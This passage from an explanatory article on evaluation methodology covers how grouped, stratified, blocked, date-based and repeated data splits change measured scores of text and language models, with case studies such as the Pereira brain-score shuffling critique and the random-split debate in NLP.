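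scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* does this if the user supplies the passage numbers and turns shuffling on, an option that the library has offered only since version 1.6. Without shuffling, the function always returns the same folds. With shuffling, it gives each fold about the same number of groups, whatever their sizes, according to the user guide. The function's own reference page has this the other way round, so it's worth printing the fold sizes when groups differ in length. For repeated single splits there is GroupShuffleSplit, which holds out a random set of groups each time. The popular convenience function for a training/test split, train_test_split, cannot take groups into account at all.

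*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends using a hash function to assign groups to folds. The function turns a group's name into a number that never changes, and the remainder after dividing by five gives the fold. Existing passages therefore stay in the same fold when someone adds data. A shuffle with a fixed seed would give different folds, and a passage may move from the test set to the training set without any warning. However, hashing produces folds of unequal size. With 250 passages, a fold would get 50 on average, but anything from about 38 to 62 would be normal. For a fixed dataset of this size, shuffling once and saving the fold numbers in a file is simpler.

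Researchers who cut texts into pieces should assign the texts to folds before cutting them, as *CHiPS* does for Romanian literary works. *CHiPS* also keeps pieces of the same text together when it splits off validation data for choosing the model's settings. Tuning on a random validation split would tend to favour settings that reward memorising passages, and the method would then score lower on the grouped test than it could have with better settings.

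If a model tends to get whole passages right or wrong, a single grouped split gives a noisier score than a random one because its test set covers fewer passages. In the invented dataset, a random test set of 200 sentences includes sentences from about 148 passages, while a grouped one covers only 50. Using all five folds removes this disadvantage, because together they cover all 250 passages whether the split is random or grouped.

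When examples are related in several ways, grouping by every relation at once can put nearly all of them in one group. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) uses 1,833 pairs of database code, each with an Oracle version and a PostgreSQL target. Some pairs share a target and others share a family of documentation pages. If A shares a target with B, and B shares a family with C, all three must stay together, and chains like this joined 1,754 pairs (96%) into a single group. Grouping by target alone gave 664 groups, the largest with 51 pairs. It reduced the proportion of test pairs that share a target with a training pair from 72% to zero, but 88 of the 113 documentation families in the test set still occurred in training. A reasonable compromise is to group by the relation that reveals the most about the test answers and report the remaining overlap.

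### Balancing the labels

Stratification is an easy way to avoid folds with no examples of a rare label. In the user guide's example, which has five rare examples among 50, even a shuffled test fold of 17 would contain none of them about 11% of the time. Stratification splits them two, two and one across the three test sets.

Stratifying does little when the classes are already balanced. Eve and colleagues found that it left the variance of the scores essentially unchanged for three image classifiers on such a dataset. The exception was a network that had learned almost nothing and predicted nearly the same label every time, so its accuracy depended on that label's share of the test fold. Eve and colleagues still recommend stratifying, but not as a substitute for repeated splits.

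The user guide warns that stratification makes folds more alike than independent samples would be. This matters for significance tests because the spread between fold scores can understate the real uncertainty, especially with rare classes.

StratifiedGroupKFold keeps groups whole while trying to give each fold a similar share of each label. It assigns groups to folds one at a time and never moves them afterward, so it may miss a perfect balance that exists. Shuffling changes the order only among groups whose labels are equally uneven. When most groups have a similar mix of labels, the user guide recommends GroupKFold instead. In the invented dataset, StratifiedGroupKFold would be useful if each passage had a single label and one label were rare.

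### Blocks with a trimmed gap

Some texts, such as interview transcripts and long chat logs, have no clear groups. Each line resembles the lines near it, and the resemblance fades gradually with distance. Contiguous blocks are the natural choice for these texts. Information then leaks between training and test data only at the edges of the test blocks, and dropping the training examples closest to each test block fixes this.

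*LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compared ways of splitting recordings of brain activity from people listening to stories. Its models predict the activity from the words, and both change slowly. Shuffled folds gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones, and trimming the edges of the contiguous blocks lowered the scores further.

If the resemblance in the invented file lasted ten lines instead of stopping at the end of each passage, the researchers would drop ten training lines on each side of a test block. That would remove at most 20 of the 800 training lines, a small loss. A gap of 200 lines would remove half of the training data for the middle blocks, and the smaller training set would cause some of any drop in the score.

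Wider gaps and larger blocks also do not always make an evaluation more realistic. *Autocart* (2021), on spatial data such as environmental measurements, warns that blocks that are too large can underestimate a model's performance if it will mostly be used near the places where the data came from. For maps, *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) suggests that when researchers know how far from the training data the model will have to predict, a single split with the test data at that distance may be better than cross-validation.

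The same reasoning applies to the choice of group. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) scored one model that predicts when programmers will remove a line of code. The score, which measures how often the model ranks two lines in the right order, was 0.83 when the split grouped lines by file and about 0.75 when it grouped them by the change that added them. Testing on later code gave 0.72. Holding out whole projects gave the lowest scores, but those scores bear on a different claim, about how well the model transfers to unfamiliar projects.

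### Splits by date

If people will use a method on texts written after its training data, the test texts should be later too. The best-known text dataset with such a split is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of around 18,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups, where the task is to identify the group each post came from. Hugging Face's *20-News-Groups* page lists three versions and recommends the one sorted by date, which has duplicates removed and uses 60% of the posts for training and 40% for testing. Scikit-learn also splits the posts by date, with 11,314 for training.

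The date split is harder than a random one in one respect, because replies written within days of each other mostly end up on the same side. But it does not separate the people who wrote the posts, many of whom posted both before and after the cut-off. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* shows the effect on four of the groups. A naive Bayes classifier reached an F-score (a measure that combines missed posts and false alarms) of 0.88 on the later posts. It scored 0.77 when headers, signatures and quoted replies were removed from the test posts, and removing them from the training posts as well hardly changed the result. In scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, one clue the models used was the word "caltech", which was among the strongest signs of the atheism group because it was part of the email address of someone other participants quoted.

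The 0.88 and 0.77 scores both come from the date split, so the drop between them does not measure the effect of splitting by date. According to the dataset page, shuffling gives a "much higher" score, but the figure quoted there is also 0.88, so it is no evidence of a gap. A date split supports the narrower claim that a classifier will work on next month's posts from much the same people. To support the claim that it recognises subjects whoever is writing, researchers would have to remove the metadata or hold out authors as well.

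Splitting a small dataset by date can give the training and test texts quite different distributions, which is why Google's machine-learning course says that date splits work best with tens of millions of examples. If the test set is the last 200 of 1,000 news texts and most of them concern one election, the score depends largely on how well the method handles that election.

Using several cut-off dates helps with this, but the training sets then differ in size. Scikit-learn's TimeSeriesSplit trains on the first part of the file and tests on the next, then adds that part to the training data and repeats. With 1,000 texts and five tests, the training sets have 170, 336, 502, 668 and 834 texts, so the average score reflects much less training data than an 80/20 split provides. The function assumes that the texts are evenly spaced in time. Its gap setting should match the delay between collecting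 the training data and using the model.

### Matching the split to the claim

A new method's score can be validly compared with a published score only if both come from the same kind of split. Suppose an earlier paper reports 80.0% from random folds, and researchers test a new method on held-out whole passages and get 78.5%. The new method would appear to be 1.5 points worse, when it is 0.5 points worse on the same kind of split. The opposite mismatch would overstate the new method's performance. If the baseline scored 79.0% on a grouped split and the new method scored 81.2% on random folds, the gain would appear to be 2.2 points.

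The best solution is to run both methods on the split that fits the claim. If the baseline can't be run again, researchers can compare the methods on the published split and also report the new method's score on the better split. Readers can then see how much the new method's accuracy depends on having seen related texts, but not whether the baseline depends on them as much.

The table lists the usual cases, with the scikit-learn function that fits each.

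| Data | Claim about the method | Split | In scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated examples, in any order | It works on new examples of the same kind | Random folds with balanced labels | StratifiedKFold, shuffled |
| Groups of related examples | It works on new groups | Whole groups assigned at random | GroupKFold, shuffled, or GroupShuffleSplit |
| Groups of related examples, with a rare label | It works on new groups | Whole groups, with labels balanced as far as possible | StratifiedGroupKFold |
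| Groups of related examples | It can label the remaining examples of the same groups | Random folds, with the claim stated in the paper | StratifiedKFold, shuffled |
| A few large sources, such as five newspapers | It works on a new source | One source held out at a time, with each score reported | LeaveOneGroupOut |
| Examples related in several ways | It works on new examples of the most revealing kind of group | Grouped by that relation, with the remaining overlap reported | GroupKFold, shuffled |
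| Continuous text without clear groups | It works on other stretches of similar text | Contiguous blocks with a trimmed gap | KFold, unshuffled, with the gap removed by hand |
| Dated texts | It works on later texts | Earlier texts for training, later ones for testing | TimeSeriesSplit, or one fixed date |

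## What the choice of split did to published text results

In the invented comparison, a random split made a half-point loss look like a 1.2-point gain. Published research contains similar reversals. The best-documented one involves a dataset that researchers used to argue that language models resemble the human brain. Its structure is almost the same as that of the invented dataset, with mostly four-sentence passages.

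### Predicting brain activity from 627 sentences

For the Pereira dataset, published in 2018, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which records activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In one experiment, nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each (384 sentences), and in the other, six people read 72 passages of three or four sentences each (243 sentences). The sentences of a passage appeared one at a time, eight seconds apart. Each person read the passages three times, and the researchers averaged the recordings to reduce noise.

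To score a language model on these data, a researcher does the following:

1. Feed the model each passage up to and including a given sentence, and record the activity in one of its layers. For GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, this gives 1,600 numbers per sentence.
2. Fit a linear regression on the training sentences that predicts each voxel's response from those numbers.
3. Predict the responses to the test sentences and compare them with the recorded ones.

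The result for the best layer is often called the model's brain score. The most cited study of this kind, from 2021, computed it for 43 models on the Pereira data and two other datasets. GPT2-XL scored highest. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, and the study presented this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even untrained networks with random weights scored surprisingly well.

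The study used five random folds of sentences. For the 384-sentence experiment, this leaves 99.2% of test sentences with at least one sentence from the same passage in training, the same share as in the invented dataset. This overlap matters because brain recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so a regression can predict the response to a test sentence fairly well if it can tell which passage the sentence belongs to.

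### A control without any language in it

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, scored GPT2-XL on the same data with two kinds of split. One was shuffled, as in the 2021 study. The other held out 12 whole passages in each test fold, all on different topics, with eight folds in the larger experiment and six in the smaller. They call this a contiguous split, but it is a grouped split, because the 12 test passages are not neighbours. The shuffled folds had the same sizes, so the amount of training data can't explain any difference in scores.

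GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best and its middle layers worst with shuffled folds, but the middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in the larger experiment and −0.76 in the smaller. Studies of this dataset usually report only a model's best layer, so the choice of split determined which part of the model looked most like the brain.

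Feghhi and colleagues then built a control model that contains no information about the text except which sentences share a passage and in what order they come. They started with a table that has one row and one column per sentence, with a 1 where a sentence's row meets its own column and 0 everywhere else. They smoothed the values within each passage, so that some of each 1 spread to the columns of neighbouring sentences. Sentences in the same passage therefore have similar rows, while rows from different passages have no nonzero columns in common. The regression uses these rows in place of the 1,600 numbers from GPT2-XL.

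If the test set consists of whole passages, the control scores zero by design, because the columns for a test passage contain only zeros in the training data and the regression learns nothing about them. With shuffled folds, the control beat GPT2-XL in both experiments.

A higher score does not prove that the two models predict the same part of the brain response, so Feghhi and colleagues also fitted a regression on both together. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in held-out responses that a model explains. The part of GPT2-XL's performance that the control accounts for is

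$$\Omega = \left(1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{control}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right)\times 100\%.$$

Suppose GPT2-XL explains 4.0% of the variation, the control 5.0% and both together 5.8%. GPT2-XL adds 0.8 points to what the control explains, a fifth of the 4.0% it explains alone, so Ω is 80%. The measured values of Ω were 81.5% in the larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller, with standard errors of about 5 points.

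There are two reasons for caution about these figures. Sentences in one passage share a topic, so some of what the control predicts may reflect language after all, and we can't tell how much from these data. Feghhi and colleagues also chose the amount of smoothing that gave the control its best score, although the usual procedure picks GPT2-XL's best layer in the same way. Even so, a score from a shuffled split of these data can't count as evidence about language processing, because a model with no language input scores higher.

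### What changed in the comparison between models

The 2021 conclusions were about differences between models, so they could have survived if shuffling had raised every model's score by the same amount. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the critique, tested this with 45 models, 36 of them from the 2021 study. It also used the two other datasets from that study, which contain recordings from electrodes in five people who read 52 sentences and fMRI scans of five people who listened to eight stories.

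| Conclusion of the 2021 study | Shuffled splits | Whole passages, sentences or stories held out |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers that read left to right, such as GPT2, predict brain activity best | More of the comparisons favour them significantly | No consistent advantage over other language models |
| Models rank similarly on all three datasets | Significant correlation in every case | Significant in 1 of 9 cases |
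| Better next-word prediction goes with a higher brain score | Significant in 6 of 12 cases | Not significant in any |

The last two rows leave out the simplest models, which give each word the same vector in every context. These models score lower than the rest on both kinds of split, so including them is enough to produce a correlation.

The effect of shuffling also varied between datasets. On the electrode data, the layer scores from the two kinds of split agreed moderately well (correlations between 0.52 and 0.61), and the control accounted for just over half of GPT2-XL's performance. Feghhi and colleagues suggest that electrode signals may be less similar from moment to moment than fMRI signals. On the Pereira data, the layer scores from the two kinds of split were still negatively correlated, but the strength of the correlation depended on how Hadidi and colleagues reduced the model's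 activity on a sentence's words to one set of numbers. It was −0.60 when they used only the last word, as the 2021 study did, and about −0.85 when they averaged or summed over all words.

Using only the last word also affected the model comparison, even after the split was fixed. On the Pereira data, left-to-right models were significantly better than models that read in both directions in 51.1% of comparisons with this method, and in fewer than 10% otherwise. Shuffling was therefore not the only cause of the published ranking.

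With whole passages held out, GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed significantly above the control's. In the 2024 analysis, the model explained between 3% and 4% of the variation in voxel responses. But a sentence's position in its passage, its word count and a standard set of fixed word vectors together accounted for over 85% of what GPT2-XL explained on the Pereira data. For an untrained GPT2-XL, position and word count alone accounted for more than 98%. This undermines the idea that the architecture itself is brain-like before any training.

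The 2021 team does not seem to have published a reply, although one member, Idan Blank, also co-wrote the critique. The most detailed public response is a review of an earlier draft in *Open reviews* (2025), by a neuroscientist who works on the same kind of data. The reviewer called the point about shuffling "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would take it as a verdict on the whole field. The reviewer listed more than a dozen papers by other groups that kept neighbouring recordings together, and noted that the link between next-word prediction and brain scores has also been found in larger studies, one with fMRI data from 100 people.

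Hadidi and colleagues took a similar view in the published paper. They found eight studies that had used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. Among 28 studies that used other brain datasets, one had shuffled. They describe the wider literature on the link with next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. So the 2021 claim may well be right about language models and brains in general, but the three datasets that first supported it no longer do once the split is corrected.

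The reviewer also found a small data leak in the critique itself. The draft rescaled the regression inputs using the mean and spread of the whole dataset, so the test sentences influenced the training data. The published version computes the mean and spread from the training sentences only.

Later work has mostly adopted the stricter splits. Binhuraib and colleagues built a similar control into their software for other brain datasets, which lets users check how much of a score comes from the order of the recordings. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, used the public benchmark code with the Pereira data, split into ten folds that keep each context whole. On the 243 sentences, small GPT-2 models trained on English stories reached an average correlation with the brain responses of 0.122, compared with 0.069 for models trained on program code and 0.064 for untrained ones. The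 gap between English and code was significant, so training on language seems to matter on these sentences when the folds are grouped.

Parra's scores and those of Hadidi and colleagues are still not comparable, because they group sentences differently. In the benchmark code, a context in the 243-sentence set is a whole topic of about ten sentences, so Parra tests on new topics. Hadidi and colleagues deliberately kept other passages on each test topic in the training data. Both designs are reasonable, but readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "grouped folds".

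### The argument over standard and random splits

Researchers in language processing had argued about splits before, and some of them recommended the same practice that went wrong with the brain data. Their test case was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers have compared taggers for decades on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with one fixed split, known as the standard split. Many language datasets have a standard split, and it often follows the order in which the texts were published or collected.

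In 2019 Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick compared taggers on the standard split and on random splits of the same data. A tagger that ranked best on the standard split was not reliably best on the random ones. They concluded that researchers should use random splits and test the differences for significance.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are too easy. They took seven tasks and compared the scores from five kinds of test set:

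- the standard split, where one existed;
- random splits, repeated and averaged;
- a split by length, which tests on roughly the longest 10% of sentences and trains on shorter ones;
- an adversarial split, which picks a random point in the data and tests on the examples closest to it, so that the test set is a region missing from the training data;
- new text of the same kind, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from the following day.

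The last of these is closest to what people want to know about a method. The table gives scores for six of the tasks as error reductions, where 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. The baseline guesses at random, except in headline generation, where it copies the input sentence.

| Task | Standard | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
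| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | none | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | none | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits gave better scores than new text on all seven tasks. On the seventh, predicting how much editing a machine translation needs, the typical error was 0.63 on random splits and 0.77 on new text.

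Søgaard and colleagues compared the tagger with and without its last layer, which chooses all the tags in a sentence jointly instead of one word at a time. On random splits, removing the layer lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.952, so the layer looked useful. On articles from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the tagger scored 0.930 without the layer and 0.927 with it, a small but significant difference in the other direction. The invented example has the same kind of reversal, but here shared passages need not be the cause. The layer may have learned patterns specific to one newspaper, which would help on random splits.

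Their evidence that adversarial splits can substitute for new text is weaker. They report that the adversarial scores were closest to the scores on new text, with a mean squared difference of 0.011, against 0.030 for random splits. Almost all of that reduction comes from the two tasks in which a simple classifier takes a sentence's vector as input (word classification and detecting swapped words). On emoji prediction, the adversarial score was much further from the score on new text than the random one. Adversarial splits still overestimated performance on new text in four of the seven tasks. Their first recommendation is therefore to collect several independent test sets, with adversarial or other biased splits as a fallback.

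New text is harder partly because text changes over time. For headline generation, Søgaard and colleagues trained one model on news from 1994 to 1998 and another on news from 1999 to 2003, and tested both on news from 2004. The model trained on older news had only about half the advantage over copying the input. Part of the loss came from a spelling change, as headlines switched from "U.S." to "US" over those years. A random split of the whole period would hide this loss.

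The two papers' findings are compatible, although the papers are often cited as opposites. Gorman and Bedrick showed that one frozen split is a single draw, and that a ranking based on it can be an accident of which sentences ended up in the test set. Søgaard and colleagues showed that redrawing splits from a collection can't measure performance on other sources, because all its sentences come from the same source. In the tagging row of the table, the standard and random splits gave practically the same score, 0.961 and 0.962, and both were well above the 0.927 on new text. Switching from the standard split to random ones would therefore have made rankings steadier but left nearly all of the overestimate of performance on new text.

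In a 2020 follow-up, Piotr Szymański and Gorman stated the main assumption behind Gorman's side of the argument. They wrote that their estimates are valid only to the extent that the datasets are a representative sample of some coherent population. With the invented dataset, the researchers can partly address both objections by drawing several new splits and keeping passages whole in each, but they would still be testing on passages collected in the same way as the training passages.

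### Names that appear on both sides

Random splits can also leak information through single words. In named-entity recognition, a model finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. If a name occurs in both training and test sentences, the model can get it right from memory, even if the sentences come from different documents. Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, measured the effect with three current models on five standard benchmarks. F-scores were 2% to 10% lower on names absent from the training data than on names present in it, and the overall score was more inflated when the training and test sets shared more names.

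They propose a split that treats the dataset as a network and looks for the cut that leaves the fewest names on both sides. This brings the overlap close to zero. Whether it is the right split depends on the claim, as it does with passages. The names of the same heads of state keep appearing in the news, so a test without familiar names would underestimate a system that reads news. If the claim is that a method recognises names from context, the overlap is leakage. It makes sense to score familiar and unfamiliar names separately, as Gupta did with repeated and new purchase texts, because that serves both claims and doesn't require a new split.

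### How far a harder split can lower a score

Since 2021, researchers have proposed many ways to make test sets harder. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, collected 31 splitting methods in one Python library and measured how several of them affect the scores of the same simple models. They turned each text into a vector with a fixed encoder, trained a linear classifier on 70% of the examples and averaged the results over ten seeds. The table gives the score on a random split (balanced accuracy, or F-score for the last dataset) and the points lost on three harder splits. The cluster split groups similar texts and holds out whole groups. The distance split tests on the texts furthest from the centre of the data.

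| Dataset | Task | Random split | Cluster split | Distance split | Hardest split tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | question types | 87.2 | −13.4 | −35.5 | −36.1 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 89.3 | −6.8 | −29.1 | −29.1 |
| AG News | news topics | 89.5 | −13.4 | −25.8 | −33.2 |
| CLINC-150 | user requests | 97.7 | −6.2 | −8.4 | −18.8 |
| DBpedia | encyclopedia topics | 97.8 | −4.5 | −8.5 | −15.9 |
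| CoNLL-2003 | named entities | 72.1 | −11.6 | −14.1 | −14.1 |

Random splits that also balance the labels changed the classification scores by at most half a point, so the drops are not an artefact of the procedure, and they are much larger than the gains that papers report. On TREC, the choice among these splits changes the score by up to 36 points, so results from papers that used different splits could not be compared.

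The drops do not measure how much a random split overestimates performance in real use. On AG News, CLINC-150 and DBpedia, the hardest split grouped similar texts and filled the test set first with those labelled differently from most of their group. Such texts are hard partly because they are unusual, and some may be mislabelled. In real use, they would be mixed with ordinary texts.

An earlier experiment on hate speech shows the same effect more directly. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) grouped posts by how a trained model represented them internally and held out the groups furthest from the rest for testing. On 22,317 Reddit comments, four models had F-scores for hateful posts of about 82% on random splits and mostly between 0% and 25% on the new splits. On a second dataset, they also tested the models on posts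 set aside beforehand. Models trained on the new split did about as well on these posts as models trained on a random split, so they had learned the task normally and failed only on the kinds of posts that the new split had removed from training.

A test set can be very different from the training set without being harder. One method in Splytters tries to make the two sets as dissimilar as possible. On SST-2, it put short sentences in the training set (7.2 words on average) and long ones in the test set (15.3 words). A second classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, but the sentiment classifier's accuracy did not drop, because it is about equally accurate on short and long sentences. On TREC, the same method lowered accuracy by 36.1 points. Larson and Shah therefore recommend reporting the dissimilarity between the two sets alongside the score, and using more than one splitting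 method.

When two methods are compared on a small benchmark, hard splits are best used to check the ranking. If the new method leads on both grouped random folds and a cluster split, its gain is less likely to depend on training texts that resemble the test texts. If the order changes, the paper should report that. The size of the drop from one split to the other is of little use unless the hard test set resembles text on which people will use the method.

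### When a split in file order misleads

None of these studies documents a small text dataset on which splitting the file in its existing order gave a wrong result by itself. This is only weak evidence that such splits are safe. When a file is sorted by label, the scores are so low that the researcher notices and fixes the split before publishing. An unusually easy or difficult last fifth of a file is harder to notice, because the score looks normal unless someone compares it with one from another split.

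Standard splits often follow the order of the texts. In the translation task from Søgaard and colleagues, the typical error was 0.50 on the standard split, 0.63 on random splits and 0.77 on new text from a second, unofficial test set. The standard split gave the most optimistic result, although it is not clear that the order of the texts was the reason. On headline generation, the standard split's score (0.073) was very close to the score on new text (0.069), while the random splits were too high at 0.095. A standard split can therefore be a better or worse guide to results on new text than a random one, and a single score doesn't show which.

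Keeping neighbours together can fail in another way, as the Pereira data show. Holding out whole passages removed the leak between sentences of one passage, but brain responses still varied with a sentence's position in a similar way across passages. A model could therefore score above zero on new passages by encoding only sentence position and length, as the untrained GPT2-XL apparently did. Text datasets with a regular layout have the same weakness. If the first sentence of each invented passage were usually positive and the last usually negative, a classifier could use clues to position, such as an opening phrase, and a grouped split would not reveal this. The researchers can check for it by training a classifier only on each sentence's position in its passage, using the same grouped folds, and comparing its accuracy with the baseline's 80.0%.

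## Repeating runs: what to vary and how often

Even with the right kind of split, each new draw gives a different score. If the researchers with the invented dataset hold out 50 of its 250 passages, another draw would hold out a different 50, which may be easier or harder. Averaging several runs reduces this kind of random variation, but only if it comes from something that changes between runs.

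### What can differ between two runs

The table lists the main sources of variation. The last two apply to prompted language models, which get an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples (demonstrations) instead of training on the task.

| Source | What changes | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples | The sentences that determine the score | Draw a new split |
| Training examples | The sentences the model learns from | Draw a new split |
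| Seed | Starting weights and order of training examples | Set a new seed |
| Tuning | The settings that the search selects | Repeat the search in each training part |
| Sampled answers | The model's answer to the same question | Ask each question several times |
| Demonstrations | The solved examples in the prompt | Draw new ones from the training part |

Choosing the wording of a prompt is part of tuning, because researchers usually try several wordings and keep the best. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, point out that nobody expects researchers to report every prompt they tried, which leaves room for honest error and selective reporting.

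If every run uses a new data split, a new seed and a new hyperparameter search, the scores reflect all three sources of variation, so there is no need to measure each one separately. The average score estimates the method's expected accuracy.

### Repeating on a frozen split

Many papers on neural networks train the same method with five seeds on one frozen split and report the mean. The variance of that mean has two parts:

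$$\text{Var}(\text{mean of } K \text{ runs}) = v_{\text{split}} + \frac{v_{\text{seed}}}{K}.$$

Here $v_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance due to the seed, which shrinks as K grows. The other part, $v_{\text{split}}$, comes mostly from which examples happen to land in the test set, and extra seeds don't reduce it.

Suppose that in the invented dataset the split contributes a standard deviation of 2.4 points and the seed 1.5 points. The variances add, so one run has a standard error of √(2.4² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.8 points. Averaging five seeds on the same split lowers it to 2.5, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 2.4. The five scores differ only because of the seed, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Researchers who calculate the standard error from those scores would get 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.7 and report 81.2 ± 0.7, although the true standard error is 2.5.

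A method without randomness, such as ordinary ridge regression (a linear model that keeps its coefficients small), gets the same score every time on a fixed split. The standard deviation between runs is zero, which makes the result look perfectly certain.

### Why resampled splits have a floor

Averaging over resampled splits reduces the luck of the test set too, but cannot remove it, because the splits share sentences. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one split's score and $c$ the covariance between the scores of two splits. The variance of a sum of K scores is $Ks^2 + K(K-1)c$, and dividing by $K^2$ gives the variance of their mean:

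$$\text{Var}(\text{mean of } K \text{ splits}) = \frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,c.$$

As K grows, the first term goes to zero and the second goes to c, which is the floor. The floor is not zero because the scores of different splits are correlated (fold dependence).

In 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio suggested approximating c, the covariance between the scores from two random splits, by the test share times $s^2$, the sample variance of the scores. Two random test sets of 200 sentences out of 1,000 have 40 sentences in common on average, a fifth of each set. If the model got each sentence right or wrong regardless of its training data, the two scores would have a correlation of exactly 0.2.

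The table applies the formula with c = 0.2 × $s^2$ and a standard error of 2.8 points for one split. The figures assume the sentences are independent and would all be higher if the sentences were related. The last column shows what researchers would get by dividing the standard deviation of their K scores by √K.

| Splits (K) | Variance of the mean | Standard error (points) | Standard error calculated from the spread (points) |
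|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 $s^2$ | 2.8 | – |
| 5 | 0.36 $s^2$ | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.24 $s^2$ | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.21 $s^2$ | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| No limit | 0.20 $s^2$ | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The floor of 1.3 points is the standard error of a single test on all 1,000 sentences. Under this approximation, unlimited resampling gives the same precision as testing once on the whole dataset. The values in the last column keep shrinking because overlapping splits give similar scores. The spread of those scores therefore understates the uncertainty, and a significance test that relies on it produces more false positives as K grows.

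Five random splits are also an inefficient use of five training runs, because each sentence has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of never being in a test set. Five-fold cross-validation tests every sentence once and, by the same approximation, reaches 1.3 points with five runs. Eve and colleagues compared the two methods for three image classifiers. Five folds did better than five random splits for all three, clearly so for one, but after 20 runs there was no reliable difference.

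### How much resampling gained in practice

The approximation suggests that there is little point in using many more than five splits. Eve and colleagues tested this with the sample gain, their term for how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. With a 20% test share, the approximation gives a sample gain of 2.8 for five splits and 4.2 for 20, and the gain can never exceed 5.

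Measuring the real gain requires knowing each model's true accuracy, which the researchers estimated using very large datasets. In each repetition, they drew a small study set, split it up to 200 times, and compared each model's test score with its score on a huge separate set (100,000 simulated examples or 600,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops). They ran 1,000 repetitions on simulated data and 50 on real data.

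| Data and method | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation, c = 0.2 × $s^2$ | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Simulated, ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Simulated, small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Simulated, regression on random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Yelp, BERT | 3.7 | 7.4 | not run |
| Yelp, XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 | not run |
| Yelp, Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 | not run |

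Ridge regression follows the approximation almost exactly. The neural networks do better than it predicts, because they get different examples wrong depending on their training data and seed. Testing the same review again with another model therefore adds information. If half of the models get a review right, it contributes 0.5 to the average instead of 0 or 1, which makes the average steadier. The sample gain can therefore exceed 5, even though the dataset is only five times as large as one test set.

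The gains on real data are less certain than the simulated ones. The 95% interval for XLM-RoBERTa is 7.9 to 16.7, and estimates from only 50 repetitions tend to be somewhat too high. More importantly, the sample gain covers only the uncertainty that comes from the test set. It leaves out uncertainty from the training data, because each model's score is compared with that model's own true accuracy. All the splits train on parts of one dataset, so if that dataset happens to be poor training material, every run is affected. The total uncertainty about a method therefore falls by less than the gain suggests.

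Eve and colleagues also compared frozen and resampled splits at equal cost, with 20 training runs each on 100 simulated training examples.

| Method | Sample gain, frozen split | Sample gain, resampled splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Small neural network | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Regression on random features | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Resampling the data split cut the standard deviation of the averaged score by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 for every method tested. It takes no extra computing, so the only good reason to keep a fixed split is to compare with a baseline that someone else scored on it.

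### When occasional failures decide the ranking

With 3,000 training reviews from Yelp, BERT was on average 0.56 points more accurate than XLM-RoBERTa, its multilingual relative. A single split ranked BERT first in only 24% of the 50 repetitions. With larger test sets, that share was at most 18%.

This happened because XLM-RoBERTa usually won but sometimes failed to learn and scored very badly, which pulled down its mean. A single split rarely includes such a failure, and a larger test set only makes it more certain that XLM-RoBERTa won that particular run. With 20 splits, BERT came first in 56% of the repetitions, which is much better than 24% but still not reliable.

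Whether BERT is better depends on the use. Someone who trains a model once and would notice a failed run might prefer XLM-RoBERTa. A claim of higher mean accuracy needs enough runs to include the failures. If one run in 20 fails, there is a 77% chance that five runs will include no failures and a 36% chance that 20 runs will include none.

Repeated splits helped more where no such failures interfered. On scans of lymph nodes with 240 training images, one network was 0.9 points better than another. The better network ranked first in 46% of repetitions with a single split and in 82% with 20 splits.

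### Lucky splits in small datasets

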